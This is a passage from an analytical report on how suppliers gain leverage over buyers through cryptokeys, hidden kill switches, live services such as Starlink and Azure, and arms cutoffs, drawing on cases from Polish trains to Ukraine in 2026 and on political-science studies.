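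*Marine Corps Military Global Positioning System (GPS) Cryptokey Loading Compliance* (2018), a US Marine Corps order in force until July 2025, required users to load at least one valid key to receive the encrypted signal, and to load one type of key every year. If keys last P months, a buyer holds k more for later periods, and the supplier stops issuing keys at a random moment, the buyer loses the signal after (k + ½) × P months on average. A buyer with annual keys and none in reserve would keep the signal for six months on average, though it could lose it after one day or after nearly a year. The number of future keys that allied forces hold does not seem to be public. Washington could presumably cut off the signal sooner by changing the keys early, but it would then have to supply new ones to its own forces and every other ally.

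A receiver without keys can still use the open signals if its settings allow. These are accurate enough for most peacetime navigation, but they are easier to jam or forge than encrypted ones. Many weapons also have inertial sensors that track their movement, although the errors grow with time. The Marine Corps order allowed some exceptions to the use of encrypted GPS, but none for critical tasks such as locating targets or directing close air support.

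The order also noted that encrypted GPS lets American forces attack an enemy's satellite navigation. They can jam the open signals over a battlefield while still navigating by the encrypted ones. An ally fighting nearby that had lost its keys could be jammed along with the enemy.

A newer encrypted signal, M-code, preserves this dependence. GAO describes it as stronger and more secure. The manufacturer L3Harris says that its receiver can use M-code satellites "when supplied with M-code keys". Allies need American hardware as well as keys. Louie's *SMC equips military GPS capability to Allies* describes a three-year arrangement under which the United States lends partners M-code receiver cards for testing. It took effect in December 2020, when Canada became the first partner to sign. GAO later reported that the Pentagon itself faced years of delay and potential shortages of chips and cards.

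Of the three designs, a renewable key is the best suited to bargaining. The buyer knows it depends on the keys, and the supplier can make a specific threat, restore service by issuing another key, and withhold keys from one country without affecting others. But if Washington withheld keys from an ally, that ally would be less useful in any operation alongside American forces, which would also harm the United States.

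### What researchers found in Polish trains

The best-documented hidden function is in civilian equipment. Newag, a Polish manufacturer, builds the Impuls electric trains that several Polish railways use. An independent workshop called SPS serviced some of them for the Lower Silesian Railway and then could not get them to start. When its staff coupled a working Impuls to one of the dead trains to tow it away, the working train stopped too. Another Impuls failed in similar circumstances at a workshop in Szczecin.

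More than half of the trains were eventually out of service, and the railway had to change its timetable, according to RailTarget. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked them, but the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. SPS was paying a contractual penalty for every day of delay, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers.

Dragon Sector copied the software from the trains' controllers and translated the machine code into a form that people could analyse. The Polish press published Dragon Sector's findings in late 2023. *Newag admits* (Woźniak, 2024) describes several conditions that locked trains, including standing still for more than 21 days and being inside areas, defined by GPS coordinates, that covered independent maintenance yards. According to Rollingstock World, the Polish news site Onet also reported trains that failed to start after travelling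 a million kilometres.

One train, 31WE-015, locked itself every year from 21 November to 1 December and again from 21 December to 1 January. A program would produce this pattern if it checked separately whether the month was November or later and whether the day was the 21st or later. An independent yard was due to service the train in November 2021.

Dragon Sector unlocked most of the trains by changing stored settings. It did not alter the software, because the railways would then have needed to get the new version certified. It therefore left train 31WE-015 as it was. Poland's national computer emergency response team considered the group's conclusions trustworthy.

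Newag denies building in any locks. Its spokesman said in April 2024 that the source code contained no such function, and the company had earlier suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software. In a white paper, Newag (2025) called the accusation absurd, saying that maintenance made up only about 5 per cent of its business and that the company depended on a reputation for reliable trains.

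There is strong evidence that the locks existed, and circumstantial evidence points to Newag as the company that installed them. A competitor would have had little reason to lock trains inside independent workshops, and Newag's technicians could unlock them but never explained how. Newag also weakened its own suggestion about Dragon Sector by stating in court papers that the researchers had installed no modified software.

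### The lawsuits

Newag sued SPS and the researchers in a Warsaw court for copyright infringement and defamation, seeking about €1.4 million. According to Krechetov and Savenkova, SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and damages, and the antitrust authority and prosecutors had also taken up the case. At the first hearing, on 28 August 2024, the judge rejected Newag's request to hold the trial in private. It is unclear how far the litigation had progressed by late 2026, and no judgment about who installed the locks seems to be public.

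The copyright claim may never resolve that question, because it depends on whether the researchers were allowed to analyse the software. The EU's highest court has ruled that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors, including by disabling a function that stops the program from working properly. Newag argues that the researchers corrected no error because they changed only a stored value. Woźniak objects that they could hardly have known which value to change without first studying the program.

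The locks did not need a remote command. Dragon Sector said that nobody could update the trains' software over a mobile network or the internet, Railway Technology reports. Disconnecting equipment from every network therefore does not protect a buyer against a lock triggered by a date or a place. But a lock that operates every November whatever the buyer does gives the supplier leverage only if the supplier offers to unlock the equipment in return for something.

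### Exocets in 1982 and Syrian radars in 2007

The best-known military allegations have much less evidence behind them. In the 1982 Falklands War, Argentina hit three British ships with French-made Exocet missiles. A 2005 book by Ali Magoudi, President François Mitterrand's psychoanalyst, says Mitterrand told him he had given Britain secret codes to disable the missiles after Margaret Thatcher threatened Argentina with nuclear weapons. A reader's comment on MercoPress (2022) quotes the passage and dates the conversation to 7 May 1982. In 2022 senior British MPs called for an inquiry into whether France had misled Britain about a kill switch. The Week's *France and the Falklands War missile* (2022) reports that Mitterrand had denied any such feature existed.

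Exocets hit the Atlantic Conveyor on 25 May and HMS Glamorgan on 12 June, so if Britain had working codes by 7 May, they did not protect either ship. Mitterrand may have been referring to technical details of the missile's radar, which could have helped British ships jam it without a kill switch. Proving the allegation would require a design document or a surviving missile with a mechanism for receiving a disabling command. Evidence that a British ship had sent such a command would also help. Nobody seems to have published any of these.

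In September 2007, Israeli aircraft raided a suspected nuclear site in Syria, and Syria's supposedly modern radar gave no warning. *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (Adee, 2008) traces the kill-switch theory to bloggers, who speculated that Israel had disabled the radar through a hidden "backdoor" in its commercial chips. Early accounts of the raid instead credited sophisticated jamming, according to Infowarrior's *Old Trick Threatens the Newest Weapons*.

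Jamming would explain the radar's failure to give warning without any sabotage of the chips. To prove the theory, investigators would have to identify the chip, find the backdoor in a sample and show that a signal reached the chip during the raid. There seems to be no public evidence of this kind. Even if the theory were true, the company that sold Syria the radar might not have known about the backdoor, because a chip maker or an intelligence agency could have added it.

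Electronic Warfare News' *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (2008) reproduces a similar claim from the same article. An anonymous American defence contractor said that a European chip maker had built a remote kill switch into its processors, and that French companies had used these processors so that France could disable equipment that fell into hostile hands. The magazine could not confirm the account.

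### Why an arms maker would hesitate

A company that hid a switch in an exported weapon would be risking its sales to every customer for the ability to disable the equipment of one. It would also have to keep the secret for as long as the weapon stayed in service. If the chance of discovery were 2 per cent a year (an invented figure), the chance that somebody would find the switch within 30 years would be

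1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

In Magoudi's account, Mitterrand himself worried that French exports would suffer if customers learned of the codes.

A hidden switch would also give the supplier less than it might seem, because the supplier can already do much of the same damage, more slowly, by withholding parts and data. Such a switch is better suited to surprising an enemy than to changing a customer's conduct, because the supplier cannot threaten to use it without revealing that it exists. The buyer could then look for it, and other customers might soon hear about it.

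This argument is weaker for a government that ordered a switch or a spy who planted one, because neither would bear most of the lost sales. A scandal also does not always ruin a company. Newag's revenue rose by 50 per cent in 2025 and its profit nearly tripled, according to Quartr's *Newag (NWG) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. However, trains take years to order and build, so any lost orders may not yet show in those figures, and an air force that suspected sabotage might react more strongly than a railway.

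### Why a buyer cannot rule one out

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into the machine code that runs on the equipment. A buyer usually receives only the machine code. Dragon Sector showed that experts can still find a hidden function in it, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists.

Testing cannot prove that equipment has no hidden functions. If a 64-bit number triggers one, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities, and a tester trying a million every second would need more than 580,000 years to try them all. A timer can be just as hard to detect. Infosec Institute's *Hardware attacks, backdoors and electronic component qualification* describes "ticking time bombs" that activate after a device has been running for a set period, which may be longer than any test.

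Having the source code would help a buyer, who would still have to check that the delivered software came from that code and that the chips had no extra functions. In late 2007 the Pentagon released details of a three-year programme to find out whether anyone had tampered with its chips, according to Newswise's *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*.

Schneier (2012), in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, quotes researchers who said they had found a backdoor in an American military chip and extracted its key. But manufacturers also build special access into chips for testing, so hidden access does not by itself prove sabotage.

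The Polish trains kept failing in ordinary service, which gave SPS a reason to pay for an investigation and gave the researchers several failures to compare. If a supplier reserved a disabling switch for wartime, a military buyer might have no failures to investigate until it needed the equipment to fight.

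## Live services that a supplier can restrict or withdraw

A supplier that runs a service on its own machines can cut off a buyer without building a disabling mechanism into the buyer's equipment. A Ukrainian soldier's satellite terminal works only while the network accepts its signal, and the company running the network can change the conditions at any time. A ministry that rents cloud computing is in a similar position because its files and programs sit in the supplier's data centre. An army that relies on an ally's intelligence is also dependent, because information such as a missile launch warning soon goes out of date and the ally must keep supplying more.

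A supplier can cut off a live service within minutes and restore it just as fast. A government that gives way to recover a satellite link can therefore find out the same afternoon whether the supplier has kept its word, whereas one that gives way to recover a supply of engine parts may wait months for working aircraft. But a promise to leave the service alone is also easy to break, because the supplier can cut the link again the next day.

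### How an operator limits one customer

Starlink is the satellite internet service of SpaceX, the American company run by Elon Musk. Users connect through flat antennas called terminals. Starshield, the version for governments and armed forces, uses the same satellites, and the Pentagon is its biggest customer, according to *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Ukraine has access through an agreement with the US government (Ravid, 2026, *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again*). SpaceX therefore runs the service, while the US government provides it to Ukraine and also has a say over the terms.

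To carry a terminal's traffic, a satellite operator needs to know which account the terminal belongs to and roughly where it is. The operator can then suspend an account, refuse a particular terminal or withhold service in a particular area. It can also calculate a terminal's speed from two positions. A terminal that moves 45 metres in one second is travelling at 162 km/h, and an operator with a limit of 160 km/h could disconnect it. SpaceX's method does not seem to be public, but any operator of this kind of network could apply such rules to one customer without affecting the others.

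### Crimea in 2022 and the terminals Russia was using

The best-known early dispute was over where Starlink worked. In a 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea in September 2022, and that Ukrainian naval drones on their way to attack the Russian fleet had lost their connection. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to activate it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. In 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered coverage shut off that autumn over parts of the front, including the Kherson region, while Ukrainian troops were advancing. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

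By Musk's own account, the head of a company decided whether a naval attack could go ahead. He did not have to threaten anyone, because the drones could not operate without the service.

In early 2026 Ukraine and SpaceX used the same kind of control against Russia. Russian forces had acquired terminals through intermediaries and were fitting some of them to attack drones. In February Ukraine introduced a register of approved terminals, which soldiers, companies and private users all had to join, and SpaceX stopped serving unregistered terminals in the country. Russian units complained of serious communication problems, and the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, thought Ukrainian counterattacks that month were probably exploiting these problems.

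The register let the operator distinguish between identical terminals on opposite sides of the front line. The purpose was only to damage the Russian war effort, since nobody offered to restore Russia's service in return for anything. But registration also increased Ukraine's exposure, because the operator could just as easily use the list of terminals to keep running to decide which ones to restrict.

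### The speed limit of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military communications specialist, reported that Starshield terminals now worked only at speeds of up to 100 miles per hour (161 km/h, which some reports round to 160). He said that the armed forces had received no warning and that the change had disrupted several missions, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

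Georgy Trishkin, a commentator on spaceflight, told The Insider that the civilian Starlink service had already stopped working in 2025 on drones flying faster than 160 km/h, while Starshield, the military service, had continued to work at those speeds until 13 October.

Reports differ on how severe the restrictions were in the first hours. According to RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine*, Ukraine's defence ministry announced on the evening of 14 October that it had got the usable speed up to 160 km/h. The limit may therefore have been lower at first, or some moving terminals may have lost service altogether.

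Interceptor drones were particularly affected. Ukraine flies them into incoming Russian attack drones, and Russia was turning to faster, jet-powered models. An interceptor whose link fails at 161 km/h cannot catch a faster target from behind, so it has to launch from near the target's path and meet the target there. With ten minutes' warning, an interceptor can reach any point within 53 kilometres at 320 km/h but only within 27 kilometres at 160 km/h, so halving the speed cuts the area that one launch site can protect by three quarters.

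Strike drones had a different problem. Cook (2026), in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, reports that the limit halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones, and that Ukraine used Starshield for strikes up to about 200 kilometres behind the front. At 320 km/h a drone covers that distance in 38 minutes, and at 160 km/h it needs 75. Suppose that air defences are equally likely to shoot it down in every minute of the flight. If λ is that risk per minute, D the distance and v the speed in kilometres per minute, its chance of getting through is

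exp(−λ × D/v)

Halving v squares the chance of getting through. In an invented example, a drone that would have got through 70 per cent of the time now gets through 49 per cent of the time, so losses rise from 30 to 51 per cent. A limit that leaves every drone able to fly can still make losses too high for a mission to be attempted.

Ukrainians disagreed about how much the limit mattered. Andrii Biletskyi, commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, said the changes had affected military operations only briefly and that civilians had suffered more. A soldier near Kupiansk told Cook that his unit lost very valuable time because of the restrictions. Both may be right, since a corps holding trenches mostly uses stationary satellite links, while crews hunting attack drones need links that work while moving fast.

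The limit lasted ten days. President Donald Trump claimed for several days that the service was fully restored, but on 23 October it was still restricted, according to Euronews' *Starlink restrictions not lifted in Ukraine despite Trump's claims* (2026). The next day Defence Minister Yevhenii Khmara said his ministry was recording stable connections above 400 km/h. He credited "direct dialogue" and President Volodymyr Zelensky's diplomacy, according to ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026).

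### The limit returns

The restored service lasted less than three weeks. On 12 November Zelensky said that units had been recording systematic speed restrictions along the entire front line and in occupied territory. A Ukrainian official told Ravid that the problem had grown from 10 per cent on the first day to 50 per cent on the second, and that by the third day all missions were failing. The official presumably meant missions that needed a fast link, because ground units were still communicating.

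This time the restriction depended on place as well as speed. A senior member of the Ukrainian military said on 27 November that it applied only over Russian-occupied territory (Myronyshena, 2026, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*). Another military source said that some strike missions had suffered extremely high losses and that commanders had cancelled others. The affected drones included the FP-2, which can carry up to 200 kilograms for up to 700 kilometres. Ukraine uses such drones against launch sites, radars, depots and air defences in the occupied regions. In a BBC interview published on 26 November, Zelensky said the restrictions were still in force, and there was no sign by early December that they had ended.

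A limit over occupied territory also weakens the defence of the rest of the country, because interceptors have less room to catch attack drones on the way in. Zelensky blamed the limit for successful strikes on electrical substations. Ukraine's prime minister said that Russia was on course to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, twelve times as many as in August. With that many in the air, some would probably have got through even without the limit, and nobody has published an estimate of how many got through because of it. ISW expected the limit to put significantly more strain on fighter jets and shoulder-fired missiles, which Ukraine would have to use instead.

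Zelensky also objected that restricting service in the occupied regions implied that they were not Ukrainian, according to Semblen's *Zelensky Reports Renewed Starshield Disruptions in Ukraine*, a digest of press coverage. An operator that varies its service by place has to decide where one side's territory ends, and both sides in a war over territory will see that as more than a technical decision.

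### Who gave the order?

Musk wrote on 15 October that the US government owned and controlled Starshield systems, and that the US military or the president therefore decided on any limits. The same day, Reuters cited two US officials and a Western official as saying that Defense Department leaders had received a message from inside the White House that the service for Ukraine needed to be slowed. They did not say who had made the decision or who had carried it out. A senior Ukrainian official said that Kyiv had called the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon and been told that it was a White House decision.

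A senior US official replied that the president had never made such a request. This denial covers only Trump, and the White House did not answer a question about other members of the administration, according to The Straits Times' report. The White House separately called the disruption a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026).

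Five days later, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* reported that, according to people familiar with the matter, Musk's decision had led to the restrictions. The headline of Arhirova (2026) quotes Trump as saying, *'It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon'*. Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied that the administration had been involved.

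Rubio had also said that the White House could not direct Musk on Starlink. Raw Story's *Bombshell report guts Marco Rubio's claim White House 'cannot direct' Musk* (2026) contrasted this with another Reuters report that the Biden and Trump administrations had both asked SpaceX several times to switch Starlink on or off in various places. Rubio could still be literally correct, because asking is different from directing. Both sets of anonymous sources could also be right if somebody in the White House made a request and Musk chose to grant it. Officials and Musk each had an obvious motive to blame the other.

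After the service returned, Musk gave a different explanation. *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (Zoria, 2026) quotes him as writing, "We simply enforced our terms." He said that Ukrainian troops had been using civilian Starlink for lethal attacks, in breach of its terms of service, and that SpaceX had closed this loophole. This does not fit easily with his earlier statement that the decision on Starshield belonged to the government, because the failures Ukraine reported were on Starshield. It is also unclear why a company enforcing its terms would have restored full speed ten days later. SpaceX may have restored the Starshield terminals and kept the restriction on civilian ones.

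It is hard to tell from outside which uses belong on Starlink and which on Starshield. Ravid (2026), in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*, assigns interceptor drones to Starlink and offensive operations to Starshield, but his November report and Cook both put interceptors on Starshield. Given this disagreement, some Ukrainian units may well have had terminals on the wrong plan.

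In November SpaceX called Zelensky's claim false and said that there had been no change. But Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington said that SpaceX had told Kyiv the restrictions came from a technical issue, according to RBC-Ukraine. On 16 November Trump said that he had not heard of any renewed limits, as EconoTimes' *Trump Says He Has Not Heard of Ukraine's Reported Starshield Limits* (2026) reports. Two days later Musk accused Zelensky of lying and said that SpaceX had declined a request to use commercial Starlink for offensive operations.

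An accident is the least convincing explanation, at least for November. A random fault would be unlikely to begin at exactly 100 miles per hour, a round number and the threshold already used for civilian terminals. In October, SpaceX could conceivably have put military terminals under civilian rules by mistake, but it is harder to explain how a mistake would then affect only the front line and the occupied regions. Somebody probably set the November limit on purpose, but the public evidence does not establish who.

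Congress may eventually find out. In October, Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, announced an inquiry into the Pentagon's role. In November, the Democratic senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons told Musk to preserve SpaceX's records on the restrictions since 1 September, and to confirm in writing by the end of the month that he would.

### Was there a demand?

In October Washington wanted Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Fuel prices had risen sharply since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, midterm elections were approaching, and Trump blamed the Ukrainian attacks. At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, his envoys Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff told Ukrainian officials that the United States was frustrated by the strikes, which it had repeatedly asked them to stop. On 13 October, the day before the speed limit appeared, Zelensky told NPR that the administration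 had threatened to end intelligence sharing unless the strikes ceased.

That sequence included an explicit demand and an explicit threat, but the threat concerned intelligence. No American official is known to have told Kyiv that the satellite links would slow down unless it spared the refineries, or would recover if it did. Zelensky inferred the connection and saw the limit as retaliation.

The limit could not have protected the refineries directly. Trishkin said that Starlink had never worked over Russian territory, and that drones crossing the border switched to other methods, including mobile networks with Russian SIM cards. The limit mainly affected interceptors and attacks on occupied Ukraine. If it was related to the refineries, it must have been meant as pressure or punishment.

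The speed limit seems to have failed as pressure on Kyiv. Trump had declared an "energy ceasefire" earlier in October, and observers recorded no Ukrainian strikes on refineries for several days afterwards, although Moscow disputed this. Ukraine resumed the strikes on 15 October, the day after the speed limit appeared. The service came back nine days later without any public Ukrainian concession on refineries. Zelensky thought publicity had helped to restore it, according to NV's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense*, and there had been bipartisan criticism in Washington. Kyiv could have promised something privately, but it was still attacking Russian industry on the day the limit ended.

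The November limit came with even less explanation. Ukrainian officials told the Financial Times that it might be meant to pressure Kyiv during American-brokered talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November. No report identifies a concession that would have ended it.

An order that nobody admits to giving makes a poor bargaining tool. In the earlier calculation, the buyer complies when (p − q) × L exceeds C, which assumes that the cutoff depends on what the buyer does. Suppose that Kyiv sees only a chance a that the limit is a response to its refinery strikes, and thinks that otherwise the limit will stay or go regardless. Kyiv then complies only if

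a × (p − q) × L > C

With the numbers used before (L = 100, C = 40, p = 0.8, q = 0.1), the left side is 70 × a, so Kyiv gives way only if it is more than 57 per cent sure of the reason. It also needs to know whom to satisfy, because sparing the refineries might persuade Trump to restore the service but would achieve nothing if Musk had acted alone because he objected to armed drones.

Kyiv may have been less uncertain than the public. If American officials did tell it privately that the White House had made the decision, then a was fairly high, and Zelensky refused for other reasons. He may have thought the strikes were worth the damage, that giving in would invite further demands, or that Congress would force the service back on.

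Denial does help the supplier, which can hurt the buyer with less political backlash and can drop the restriction without appearing to back down. In this case the denials did not contain the backlash for long. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, publicly asked Musk whether he was playing politics with his products and told him that European customers were watching. According to Semblen's digest, Jim Himes, the Democrat due to take over the House Intelligence Committee in January 2027, warned that the committee could not authorise money for systems that the government would not fully control. Himes was writing on behalf of the biggest customer, and worried that SpaceX might have leverage over the United States as well.

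### The intelligence pause of March 2025

Washington had openly withheld support from Ukraine once before. On 28 February 2025, Trump and Zelensky argued in front of reporters in the Oval Office. The administration suspended military aid on 3 March, and on 5 March CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that it had also paused intelligence sharing. Cook recalls that the White House was trying to force progress in peace talks, so Kyiv knew who had ordered the pause and had a good idea of what would end it.

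The pause affected several services. Ukrainian officials told Time magazine that they could no longer detect Russian bombers taking off from airfields inside Russia. Maxar, an American satellite company, confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts in a programme that distributes commercial satellite images. Washington could block these Maxar images because Ukraine received them through a US government account. Forbes reported that the United States had also stopped supporting the electronic jammers on Ukraine's F-16 fighters. Like the F-35's mission data files, those jammers need updating as enemy radars change.

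The losses took effect at very different speeds. Warning of a bomber's take-off is useful for perhaps an hour or two, so losing it had an immediate effect. Satellite images of a bridge or depot stay useful for days or weeks. A jammer keeps working with its existing settings, so losing a few days of support probably made little difference. Accounts conflict about how complete the pause was. Witkoff said the United States had never withheld intelligence that Ukraine needed for its defence, which is hard to reconcile with what the Ukrainians told Time.

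The pause lasted about a week. On 11 March, American and Ukrainian delegations met in Jeddah, and Kyiv agreed to an immediate 30-day ceasefire if Russia also accepted it. The two governments also said they would conclude an agreement on Ukraine's minerals as soon as possible. The United States lifted the pause on intelligence sharing and resumed military aid.

Kyiv had shifted its position considerably. It had previously wanted security guarantees before any general ceasefire, and had suggested a truce limited to the air and the sea. But the concession was conditional, and Ukraine gave up little once Russia declined to accept the ceasefire on those terms. Washington's demand had a low C in the calculation, and Washington restored the service the same day.

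It is hard to say how much the intelligence pause contributed to this, because military aid was also suspended that week and European governments were urging Zelensky to repair the relationship. On 4 March, the day before Ratcliffe confirmed the pause, Zelensky had already called the Oval Office argument regrettable and said he was ready to sign the minerals agreement. At most, the timing supports the conclusion that the two suspensions together led Kyiv to agree sooner than it otherwise would have.

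The military damage from the pause is just as hard to isolate. Russian forces drove the Ukrainians out of most of the territory they held in Russia's Kursk region during and shortly after the pause. Losing American intelligence probably hurt the Ukrainians, but Russian drones had already been attacking their main supply road there for weeks, and ISW considered a direct link unclear. The pause also revived rumours of an F-35 kill switch.

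In the October 2026 episode, Kyiv said it had again gone several days without vital American intelligence on incoming ballistic missiles before the flow resumed. The United States denied holding anything back.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew services from the Israeli military on its own initiative. On 6 August that year the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, had reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the material was reportedly in a data centre in the Netherlands.

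Microsoft learned of this use from the press. An earlier review, published in May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report in August, the company opened a second review with an outside law firm. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the reviewers had relied on the company's own business records and messages and, in keeping with its privacy commitments, had not looked at the customer's stored content. The records and messages supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

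On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some subscriptions held by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. He said that Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. Other work for the ministry continued, and he said the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity services for Israel and other countries in the region. Microsoft had restricted services to one unit within a large customer, which a supplier of spare parts would find very hard to do.

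Microsoft had what Farrell and Newman call a chokepoint, because it could turn off the storage in a moment, but not much of a panopticon, because it had chosen not to see what the storage held. It needed journalists to tell it that there was a reason to act, though it could check its own billing records. A supplier whose software ran on the military's own classified network would have had even less information.

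Unit 8200 had ample time to react, because the cutoff came seven weeks after the Guardian's August article. The Guardian later reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of that article. This speed is plausible, since the archive reportedly held up to 8,000 terabytes, and a large data centre can provide a connection of 100 gigabits per second, which would transfer that much in about seven and a half days.

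Microsoft did not offer to restore the services in return for a change of practice, and there is no public evidence that Israel's surveillance became narrower. An Israeli official said the decision had not harmed the military's operational capabilities. Officials have an incentive to say this whether or not it is true, but the unit had probably secured its data before it lost access. According to the Guardian's sources, the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military seems to have confirmed this.

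## Whether cutoffs change what buyers do

Iran kept fighting without American spare parts, and Ukraine resumed its refinery strikes the day after its satellite links slowed down. Famous cutoffs like these may be unrepresentative, because disputes that buyers settle quietly rarely make the news. Political scientists have compiled larger sets of cases to find out how often suppliers get what they want. Most of this work covers American weapons sales and military aid in general, so it is only indirect evidence about parts, software or satellite links.

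### Counting American attempts

*Arms as Influence* (Sislin, 1994) examined 191 attempts by the United States between 1950 and 1992 to use arms exports to make other governments do what it wanted. Sislin classed each attempt as a success or a failure and tested 16 factors that might explain the outcome, such as the recipient's type of regime and the share of its weapons that came from the United States. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that wants Washington to sell fewer weapons, reports that 80 of the attempts (42 per cent) succeeded.

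Sislin used logit analysis, which relates each condition to the odds of success. If P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and x₁ to xₙ are the conditions, the model is

log(P/(1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

Each b measures how far a condition shifts the odds of success when the other conditions stay the same. With 80 successes and 111 failures, the average odds are 0.72. A hypothetical condition that doubled those odds would raise the chance of success from 42 to 59 per cent.

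US attempts to influence arms recipients were more likely to succeed when the United States supplied more of the recipient's arms, which supports the idea that dependence creates leverage. They were also more likely to succeed when the United States used promises or rewards, tried to change the recipient's foreign policy, or dealt with a civilian government. Attempts worked better in the first half of the Cold War, when the United States was generally more powerful.

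The finding about rewards suggests that withholding supplies is less effective, but part of the difference may come from the difficulty of the demands. Washington may offer rewards for modest requests and turn to threats once a government has refused something important.

Cato's analysts argue that 42 per cent is too high. They say 30 of the 80 successes were simply exchanges of arms for access to bases (20 cases), raw materials (five) or further purchases of American weapons (five). Excluding these leaves 50 successes in 161 attempts, or 31 per cent. That figure is somewhat too low if Sislin's failures include unsuccessful attempts at the same kinds of exchange, because those stay in the total. Still, offering new weapons in exchange for a base is closer to a purchase than to a threatened cutoff, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to leverage.

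The study's main weakness, which Cato also points out, is that Sislin looked only at immediate results. If a government gave way and then spent ten years finding another supplier, the case would count as a success. It is also hard to know whether a government that complied did so because of the arms. And 80 successes are few for testing 16 determinants, so some of the weaker patterns could be due to chance.

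Cato describes a more direct test from the 1980s. Congress had authorised the president to limit aid to countries that repeatedly voted against the United States at the United Nations. The Reagan administration began monitoring votes and issuing threats in 1986, and it reduced aid in roughly 20 cases in 1987 and 1988. Researchers found no link between the cuts and how the recipients voted. Changing a UN vote involves little material loss for a government, so either the cuts were too small to matter or governments disliked being seen to obey.

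### What military aid bought after the Cold War

Sullivan, Tessman and Li (2011), in *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*, asked more broadly whether governments that received more American military aid cooperated more with the United States. They measured cooperation with events data, which are records of how governments act towards each other, usually drawn from news reports and scored from friendly to hostile. They controlled for how similar each government's preferences were to Washington's, since a government that already agrees with Washington will look cooperative with or without aid.

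They tested three theories, which Sullivan summarises for a general audience in *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?* The "arms for influence" theory predicts that cooperation rises with aid. The "lonely superpower" theory predicts that dependence leads to defiance, because leaders don't want to look like American puppets. Under the "reverse leverage" theory, aid reflects how much Washington needs the recipient, for example for its bases or intelligence, and the recipient can exploit this need.

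The data covered 1990 to 2004 and mostly fit reverse leverage. Governments that received military aid cooperated less than those that received none. Some recipients became more cooperative as their aid increased, but formal allies were less likely to do so. The United States did not punish defiance by cutting aid. Aid often rose after a recipient became less cooperative and fell after it became more cooperative.

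A simple correlation between aid and cooperation could mislead, because the United States may send aid to places where it is having trouble. *Bang for the Buck?*, a companion paper by Tessman and Sullivan, reports using simultaneous equations, which estimate the effects of aid and cooperation on each other, and Heckman selection models, which allow for aid recipients not being a random group of governments. These methods reduce the problem but rely on assumptions that nobody can fully check. A measure based on news reports may also record more quarrels with close partners simply because journalists cover those partners more.

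A bigger limitation is that the study includes few cutoffs for defiance. If the United States did not punish defiance, p in the earlier calculation (the chance of a cutoff after a refusal) was hardly greater than q (the chance after compliance), and recipients had no reason to change course. The results are therefore good evidence that the United States seldom used its aid as leverage, but weaker evidence about what a credible threat would achieve.

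A later article, *Arms for influence?*, reaches a similar conclusion from case studies of American arms sales. It finds that the sales gave Washington little leverage and gave junior partners openings to influence Washington, often to extract more resources. It argues that this is because leverage depends more on symbolic and rhetorical moves than on material strength. A commentary in War on the Rocks describes a more practical mechanism, in which training, maintenance and joint exercises give the US military a stake in the recipient's success, which the recipient can cite when it asks for more weapons. If this is right, sustainment constrains the supplier as well as the buyer.

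### Threats that leave no cutoff to count

None of these studies can count cases in which a buyer holds back because it expects a cutoff that nobody has yet threatened. For example, a government that expects to lose its American spare parts if it buys Russian missiles may never open talks with Moscow.

In an invented example, 100 buyers are each considering a step that their supplier dislikes. Sixty drop the idea because they fear a cutoff. Of the 40 that go ahead, 15 reverse course when the supplier openly threatens them. The supplier cuts off the other 25, and five of those give in. A researcher who studied only cutoffs would find that 20 per cent succeeded, and one who also counted open threats would find 50 per cent. Neither would count the 60 buyers who dropped the idea at the start, although dependence on the supplier changed what 80 of the 100 did.

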